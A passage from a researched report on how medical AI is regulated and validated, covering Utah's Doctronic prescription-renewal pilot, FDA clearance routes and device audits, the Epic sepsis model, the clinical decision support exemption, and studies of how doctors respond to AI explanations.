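Accepting liability also differs from paying for every error. Suppose the system clears a man with retinopathy and he loses sight before his next screening. He may still have to prove negligence or a defect. As with the woman's chest X-ray, one missed case is weak evidence when the label discloses a sensitivity of 87 percent. Eye specialists could check his photographs for haemorrhages that a competent reader would have caught, but finding them would prove only that the result was wrong. No reported court decision appears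 to have tested the promise.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has given an AI more authority, on less evidence. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which Doctronic, an AI chatbot, renews prescriptions for $4. The patient chooses from about 190 drugs for long-term conditions and answers some questions. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews it or passes the request to a doctor. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so Utah used its "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials suspend rules while a company tests a new technology.

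IDx had tested its system on the task it would perform. Doctronic gave Utah a comparison of 500 urgent care cases and reported that the AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2 percent of the time. State officials said this helped them decide (Medical Economics, 2026). But urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, and Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone, 2026). Doctronic's executives would not say in the same article whether they had asked the FDA for permission. They regard the service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

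Utah therefore planned to gather the evidence during the pilot. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone, and reviewers check a sample of about 10 percent of renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. By the 3/n rule, 250 reviews without an error would show only that the error rate is below 1.2 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase in August.

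From January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests. Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events, but in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. These figures come from Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which adds that the state is now using ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, to check the company's results. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot as of July was a doctor. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and 11 of its members asked the state to halt it.

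One of their concerns was that a patient's condition may have changed since the last prescription. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably include blood tests or doctors' notes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended encouraging, but not requiring, access to fuller records, partly because the list of drugs the AI could renew already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also called for current laboratory results before the AI renewed certain blood thinners still on the list.

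Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI. Its terms of service, however, disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the Utah office proposed removing both provisions for renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but such terms could make them hard to use. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out who is responsible for such mistakes, mostly because nobody had asked them to decide.

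In October Utah announced more clinical pilots, with outside evaluators. On 24 November its AI office published a draft law that would make voluntary promises like IDx's a legal duty. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output would be liable for malpractice, as a health care provider is. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of the liable parties, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability. The draft's definition of an autonomous system seems to fit LumineticsCore, since a family doctor who cannot read a retina cannot meaningfully review the result. If so, clinics in Utah could use it only under a temporary agreement with the state, despite the FDA's authorisation.

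## How the United States clears most medical AI

IDx ran a trial because no earlier device did what its retinal system did. Most makers of medical AI can point to an earlier device, so they use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the American law on food, drugs and medical devices. They have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to the earlier device, but usually don't have to test it on new patients.

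The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries at its latest update, on 4 September 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Of these, 1,553 (96 percent) came through 510(k), according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Another 40 took the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did, and 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence. About three-quarters are for radiology, and Mesko found none that uses generative AI. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms and can miss products whose summaries don't use them (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*).

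### Substantial equivalence

A 510(k) application has four steps:

1. The maker names a predicate, a device already legally on the American market with the same intended use.
2. It compares the technology of the two products. The law allows differences that don't raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.
3. It submits performance data to show that its product is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. For software that reads scans, this often means running the program on stored images that doctors have already diagnosed.
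4. FDA reviewers examine the file and may ask for more. If they agree that the products are substantially equivalent, the FDA clears the new one and publishes a summary. If not, the maker can try De Novo or premarket approval.

None of these steps requires the maker to explain an individual output. The predicate for a neural network can even be an older program that follows rules written by a person.

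The tool that gave the woman's chest X-ray a low urgency score could have reached the market this way. Its maker might have named an earlier program that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, then compared the tool's sensitivity with the figure in that program's published summary. The two figures would come from different sets of images, so a tool tested on easier cases could appear to match a better one.

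The predicate may itself have been cleared through 510(k), and so may its own predicate. Suppose the first tool caught 95 percent of collapsed lungs, and reviewers accept each new tool if its sensitivity is within three percentage points of its predicate's. If each tool uses the previous one as its predicate, the second could catch 92 percent, the third 89 and the sixth 80. Missed cases would have risen from one in twenty to one in five, although no tool was more than three points worse than its predicate. The three-point margin is hypothetical, and reviewers might well notice the trend, but the legal test compares a product with its predicate, not with the first device in the chain.

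Special controls can limit this drift. Those for retinal software, for example, require each new maker to supply its own clinical results. Other chains of predicates can go back to products sold before 1976, which the FDA had never reviewed. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that a maker may even name a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

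### Audits of the public files

Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public documents on all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. For each device, they looked for a clinical performance study and noted its design. A prospective study enrols patients and follows a plan set in advance, as the IDx-DR trial did. A retrospective study uses existing records or images.

| Evidence reported in the FDA's public documents | Devices |
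|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 12 |
| Prospective study without randomisation | 41 |
| Retrospective study | 193 |
| Clinical study of unstated design | 259 |
| Explicit statement that there was no clinical study | 218 |
| No information either way | 180 |

Even when a maker reported a study, the documents often left out the results. Of the 505 devices with a study, the documents gave sensitivity for 183, separate data by sex for 145 and separate data by age for 117. A hospital that treats mostly elderly women usually could not learn from them how well a tool works on its patients.

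The studies also tend to be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a review of 691 devices cleared by 2023, found a median sample of 300 among the devices whose documents gave a number. If half of those 300 people had the disease and the software caught 90 percent of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 84 to 94 percent. The range would be much wider for any one age group or type of scanner.

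Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence that the devices improve health. For every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025, they used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and checked the matches by hand. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5 percent) to a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, including 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices. Twelve of the 34 had results on the registry, and twelve had a journal publication.

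Three devices were tested in trials whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the other trials measured accuracy, as the IDx-DR trial did.

The 2.5 percent figure understates how much prospective testing there has been. Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective or randomised studies in a list two-thirds as long. The census would have missed any trial that was unregistered or whose registration number did not appear on the summary page. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether makers of AI devices do less testing than makers of other devices. The finding about patient outcomes is probably more reliable, because a company whose product had been shown to save lives would want buyers to know.

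Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives as much as regulation. Investors reward a start-up for getting clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared product even if no one has shown that it helps.

### Evidence the public can't see

The FDA may have had more evidence than its public files show. The agency warns on its list page that the summaries leave out most of the information a maker may submit. Windecker and colleagues accept that FDA reviewers may have seen evidence that they themselves did not, and that some products, such as software that organises a radiologist's work list, may not need a clinical study. A maker may also have tested its software on stored patient scans and described the work as laboratory testing.

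This reply is good for the 439 devices whose documents gave no study design or didn't say whether there was a study, but weaker for the 218 whose documents said there was none. It also doesn't help a hospital, which must choose a product without seeing the confidential file. Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates safety problems in healthcare. He wants suppliers to disclose whose data they used to build and test a device, and he compares this disclosure to a nutrition label, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

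Abulibdeh and colleagues would go further and require evidence in three stages. Makers would first test a device on varied existing data, then run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and afterwards run a trial of at least 2,000 people at several hospitals to measure effects on health. Even 2,000 could be too few, because a trial would need about 13,500 patients to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 5 to 4 percent. The researchers also acknowledge that the software may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. Coleman (2026), in a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, accepts that validation has gaps but warns against slowing the field or mandating a remedy that doesn't work.

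### Approving updates in advance

The FDA's normal rule on updates resembles Levy and Perl's. A maker must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress added an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI software on 18 August 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. The maker submits the plan with its original application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

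Suppose the maker of the chest X-ray tool tested it on machines from two manufacturers and expects to add a third. The plan might let the maker retrain the network on images from the new machine and release the result if it passes two tests:

- **New machine.** The maker runs the tool on X-rays of 300 people with a collapsed lung and 700 without, from hospitals that supplied no training images. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval must be above 85 percent for sensitivity, with a similar floor for specificity.
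- **Old machines.** The new version must do at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of images from the first two machines.

If the retrained network catches 273 of the 300 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 91 percent, with a confidence interval from about 87 to 94 percent. If it also meets the other conditions, the maker can update the label, tell hospitals about the change and release the new version. With only 100 cases, the same 91 percent would have an interval starting at about 84 percent, and the update would fail. The maker couldn't use the plan to add pneumonia or to have the tool clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, because those changes would alter the intended use and need a new application.

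Such a plan depends on the quality of its tests. Suppose most of the new X-rays showing a collapsed lung come from patients who already have a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The network could learn to detect the tube, pass the test and miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the tool most. The fixed set of images would reveal this only if it included enough untreated patients. The set would also become less useful with each update, as developers fitted the network to it.

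The law keeps these updates from lengthening the chain of comparisons. A later maker may use only the version the FDA originally cleared as its predicate, not one changed under the plan.

### Adverse-event reports and recalls

Once a device is in use, its maker must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. The maker must also report malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but individual doctors may choose whether to report. Makers of 552 of the 903 devices in Windecker and colleagues' audit were eligible to report malfunctions in summary form.

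All of this depends on somebody noticing that the device may have failed, which is difficult with an opaque model. When a network gives a sick patient a low score, the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy one. A doctor at another hospital may discover the disease weeks later and see only a late diagnosis, without knowing that software was involved. Even if someone finds the score, a single miss is not clearly a malfunction, since the tool's stated sensitivity allows for some misses. Engineers also can't open the network and find a broken part, as they can with a faulty infusion pump, and running it again will give the same score.

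A serious decline can also go unnoticed when its effects are spread across many hospitals. Suppose 50 hospitals each run a tool on 2,000 X-rays a year, and one patient in a hundred has a collapsed lung. If sensitivity falls from 95 to 85 percent, missed cases across all the hospitals rise from 50 to 150 a year. Each hospital goes from about one miss a year to three, which its staff could easily put down to chance.

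In August 2026 ECRI began asking health systems to report AI errors to its own network. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a gap in clinical data that these reports are meant to fill. Schabacker said in November that reports had begun to arrive. The network still relies on staff to recognise errors.

In a recall, the maker removes a product from use or corrects it, which for software may mean issuing a patch. Windecker and colleagues found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. A later study found 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. So makers discover some wrong outputs.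 A measurement that is wrong every time is probably easier to catch than a slow rise in missed cases, because a user can check the measurement against the image.

Recall figures are limited evidence about AI. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware. By Windecker and colleagues' counts, makers had recalled 12 percent of products with hardware and 2 percent of those that were purely software. Some of the hardware recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI. The counts also don't show whether the low rate for software means that it is reliable or that its errors go unnoticed.

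Some evidence links weak testing to recalls. Only 30 percent of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57 percent of the others. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), who also studied 903 devices, found recalls more likely when information on clinical studies was missing. They estimated that devices with use-related problems had 3.3 times the recall hazard of others, but the plausible range, 0.97 to 10.7, includes no increase. Neither study shows that more testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies that test less may also be careless in other ways.

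### Measuring performance in use

The FDA has acknowledged that testing before clearance is not enough. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. New scanners, different patients or a revised clinical guideline can make a model less accurate, a problem known as drift. The agency asked hospitals and makers how they detect drift, what data they use and what prompts them to investigate, but it proposed no new rules.

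In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also covered monitoring after sale. It suggests judging risk on two scales: how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful products. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

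The most concrete step is a contract for ECRI to track how AI devices perform in American hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a plan to analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the results will take some time.

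Finding out which outputs were wrong will be harder. A computer can easily track the share of scans a tool flags, but a rise from 4 to 7 percent could mean that the tool has become worse or that the hospital has more sick patients. To measure sensitivity, reviewers have to look for disease among the patients the tool cleared. If one patient in a hundred has the condition and the tool misses a tenth of them, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 patients to find ten misses.

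That work takes less effort for tools that sort scans for radiologists, because a radiologist eventually reads every image. If a hospital kept the urgency scores for the woman and every other patient, it could compare them with the radiologists' reports without knowing how the network produced the scores. The comparison is less reliable if the radiologist sees the AI's result first and tends to agree with it. Schabacker makes the related point that a hospital can't learn how often clinicians catch the AI's mistakes just by requiring them to look at X-rays.

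The hospitals that volunteer for ECRI's programme may be those that already watch their software most closely. The contract concerns medical devices, but hospitals also use prediction software that the FDA has never reviewed.

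## Hospital sepsis alerts and the rule that doctors can check the reasoning

One such program is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it without FDA review. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death among hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Every 15 minutes the model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert if the score passes the hospital's threshold.

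The first version of Epic's sepsis model was much simpler than the networks that read X-rays. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone who had the weights could see what raised a patient's score. The model was opaque because Epic kept the formula secret.

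### Outside tests of the model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, compared Epic's sepsis scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing; Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), yet it raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients (MedCity News, 2021). Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 7 percent of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not promptly given antibiotics by doctors.

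Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The two sides therefore disagreed about which patients had sepsis, and explaining individual scores would not have settled that.

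Publishing the formula would have exposed a different weakness, its use of doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order gives her little new information. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the poor results. Performance also varied widely between hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Researchers who compared nine hospitals suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less seriously ill (Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

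In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses gradient-boosted trees. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. A person can read any one tree but can't follow how they all combine, so the model would be hard to read even with full access. The first version was a readable formula that Epic kept secret. Each hospital can also adjust the new version using data on its own past patients.

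Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It performed better than the original at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
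| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

With these thresholds, a score of 30 would set off an alert at the Michigan and Oregon sites but not at the other two. A doctor can't judge what a score means without local test results, however well she understands the model.

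Most alerts were still false. Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them, along with 163 people who didn't have it. That count of 41 excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before the blood count that the model requires. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of Michigan's cases instead of 60.

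The study may also slightly overstate the model's performance. It defines sepsis using doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new version was introduced. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

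### A sepsis tool that the FDA authorised

In April 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, through the De Novo route. It uses up to 22 facts about a patient, including blood tests and vital signs, to place the patient in one of four groups by risk of sepsis within the next 24 hours. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUC of 0.81 for patients at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

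That is no better than the figures for Epic's second version, but the two aren't comparable. Prenosis tested its tool on patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection, and sepsis is harder to pick out among them than among everyone who comes to a hospital. More importantly, Prenosis had to satisfy the FDA with evidence before selling its tool, whereas hospitals bought Epic's first version and researchers found its faults three years later.

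### The decision-support exemption

The FDA can regulate software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises doctors, known as clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
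2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The review condition makes the FDA's power depend on explainability. Congress left doctors to check software whose reasoning they can review, but the FDA may demand evidence of performance for software whose reasoning they can't, as it did with IDx. The government can also bring exempt software back under the device rules by formal order if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

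In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the exemption much more narrowly than in its 2019 draft, as Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains. The agency took "recommendations" to mean a list of options, so software that gave a single diagnosis or a risk score did not qualify. Software that advised on urgent decisions did not qualify either. The FDA was mainly concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which it expected to be worse when a doctor sees only one answer or has little time. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, objected that the FDA was adding conditions that weren't in the statute.

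In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a modest loosening. The FDA still considers software with a single output to be outside the exemption, but it won't enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also moved urgency from the definition of a recommendation to the review condition, reasoning that a hurried doctor can't review anything properly.

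In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing held in March, FDA officials gave the example of software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. This software can escape enforcement, but it remains a regulated device if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Covington points out that the agency has defined neither "clinically appropriate" nor "time critical". Software that escapes only because the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules is also in a less secure position than exempt software. It is still legally a device, and a later FDA could decide to enforce the rules without going back to Congress.

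### Applying the conditions to an opaque model

The network that gave the woman's chest X-ray a low urgency score could not qualify for the exemption, because it analyses an image. The review condition matters mainly for software that works from written records and test results.

Sepsis alerts use such records, but the FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional. By the agency's reading, Epic's model therefore needs authorisation. The guidance isn't binding, though, and the FDA does not appear to have taken public action against Epic. Epic could argue that a warning several hours ahead gives a doctor time to review the chart, and an FDA official said at the March briefing that advice about harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail the review condition. The argument is weaker where the median warning is under two hours, as at Emory, or where a doctor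 has to get through dozens of false alarms.

The rule is harder to apply to longer-term predictions. Suppose a company trains a neural network on health records to estimate a patient's risk of kidney failure within five years. The network uses single test results, gives its score to doctors and is not meant for urgent decisions, so whether the FDA can regulate it depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for the score.

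On a strict reading of the statute, a doctor can't review the basis of the software's advice, because that basis is a calculation with millions of weights. The FDA reads the statute less strictly and recommends that makers describe in plain language the inputs, the general method (which can be machine learning), the training data and the validation results. One of the FDA's examples is software trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA says it fails the review condition because its maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, whether the training and test data were independent, or the key variables behind each recommendation. An official said at the briefing that even software built on a large language model could qualify if it let a professional review the basis of its advice.

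The kidney company therefore has a strong reason to add a post-hoc explanation. If it publishes its data and test results, and the screen lists the variables that mattered most for each patient, it can argue that doctors can review the basis for the output, and sell the product without FDA review. The network would still be just as opaque. A doctor could check that the patient's listed test results were correct and medically relevant, but not whether the network had combined them sensibly. The exemption is safe for such a model only if the list matches what the network did and doctors can use it to catch mistakes.

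### How heat maps and feature scores are made

A basic heat map shows how much the score would change if each point in the image became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a common method in medical research, uses one of the network's last layers, where the image has been reduced to a grid. It measures how strongly each part of the grid raised the score, then stretches the result over the original picture. The smooth coloured patches can look more precise than the coarse grid they come from.

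In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same heat maps as before. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture and revealed little about the network. Grad-CAM and the basic gradient method passed the test.

For records, the usual method is SHAP, which Sourget and colleagues used on X-rays. It divides a score among the inputs by asking how much each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could be added. Take an invented sepsis model with two inputs, heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis:

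| Values given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical lactate, typical heart rate | 4 |
| Patient's lactate, typical heart rate | 10 |
| Typical lactate, patient's heart rate | 8 |
| Patient's lactate, patient's heart rate | 30 |

Adding lactate first raises the score by 6 points (from 4 to 10), while adding it after heart rate raises the score by 22 (from 8 to 30). The average for lactate is 14 points, and the same calculation gives 12 for heart rate. These add up to the 26-point difference between the typical score of 4 and the patient's score of 30.

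Now suppose the doctor suspects that the laboratory got the lactate wrong and that the true value is normal. Subtracting the 14 points that the explanation gives for lactate would leave a score of 16, but the table shows that the model would give 8. With a threshold of 14, as at Michigan, the doctor would expect the alert to remain when the corrected value would actually cancel it. The averages don't show that this model reacts strongly only when both values are high. A different model that simply added 14 points for lactate and 12 for heart rate would produce an identical explanation.

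Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general form of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. For sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at how the output would respond to a change in an input. The doctor would do better to answer her question directly by running the model again with a normal lactate value.

A maker can also rig an explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that based its decisions on race. SHAP explains a model by feeding it artificial mixtures of real people's data, so the researchers trained their program to recognise those mixtures and apply a harmless rule to them. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless factor. Few companies would go that far, but a regulator that accepts explanations in place of test results should know it is possible.

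### What doctors do with explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help doctors notice a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 American states for an online experiment. Each participant read short case histories of patients in respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the participants also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the image with no bearing on the diagnosis.

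| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful effect is still possible. The participants judged real patients' cases online rather than treating anyone. Two-thirds of them didn't know beforehand that an AI model could have a systematic bias, so training might help. Still, the biased model's heat maps were visibly wrong, and most doctors who saw them did not become suspicious enough to ignore the prediction.

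Other experiments suggest that the kind of explanation matters. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, while others saw similar past cases. When the advice was right, 93 percent of diagnoses were correct with the area marked, compared with 85 percent with similar cases. When it was wrong, only about a quarter were correct with either explanation. The doctors also agreed with the AI more readily and more quickly when it marked the area, which is worrying for a rule that relies on doctors to review the advice independently.

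Hur and colleagues (2025) studied SHAP scores, a kind of feature score that the kidney company might use. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, 63 physicians decided how much blood to order before an operation, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. On average they moved 50 percent of the way towards the recommendation when they saw it alone, 61 percent when they also saw SHAP scores, and 73 percent when a written clinical explanation came with the scores. The experiment measured acceptance of the AI's advice, which is good if the advice is right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do harm.

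Explanations also affect clinicians differently. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3, but this further improvement could be due to chance, and some of the sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it.

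None of these experiments tested software under the exemption, and most used images, which the exemption excludes. Doctors may find it easier to check advice that cites a guideline and matching test results. The evidence is strongest against treating heat maps and feature scores as reasons of that kind. The FDA could test whether doctors can check software's reasoning by showing them a mixture of right and wrong outputs and measuring how many wrong ones they reject. It already says it may ask for usability testing when it doubts that software meets the review condition, but an official said in March that the agency had no specific recommendations on what such tests should show.

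### Whether a model needs an explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because an explanation that was always right would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She adds that for records with meaningful inputs, a readable model is often just as accurate as a black box.

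Her case is strongest where the data contain a misleading pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and whose workings people could inspect. The model had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because doctors in the hospitals that supplied the data had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care had saved them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed such patients. Tests on past records would not have revealed the danger, because those records contained the same pattern. The researchers found the error by reading the model, and could remove it.

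Epic's history partly supports Rudin. Publishing the first formula would have exposed the antibiotics problem. The second version is harder to read and much more accurate, but this may not count against her, because Epic also changed other things, including the training data and the inputs. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested how well a readable model would do with the same improvements. A regulator could ask makers to report that comparison before accepting an opaque model. Rudin's remedy is less convincing for X-rays, where the inputs are pixels and a short readable formula isn't available.

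Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that proven reliability is enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still don't fully understand how lithium works. Doctors have also harmed patients by using treatments that were plausible in theory but later failed in trials. A doctor who demands an explanation may reject a more accurate tool for a less accurate one that feels safer.

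London is right about what approval should require, and IDx-DR shows that a regulator can work this way. But the comparison with drugs sets a high standard. Regulators approve a drug after trials on patients, and every hospital then gets the same substance. Hospitals used Epic's first model without such trials, and its second model needs a different threshold at each site. The asthma example also shows that reliability on old records isn't enough. Using a model changes how doctors treat people, so makers have to test it in use. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) tested COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model, this way in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*. After two emergency departments in San Diego introduced it, the death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers expected from earlier data. They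 had no randomised control group, so something else may have contributed, but they did measure survival, the outcome that matters to patients.

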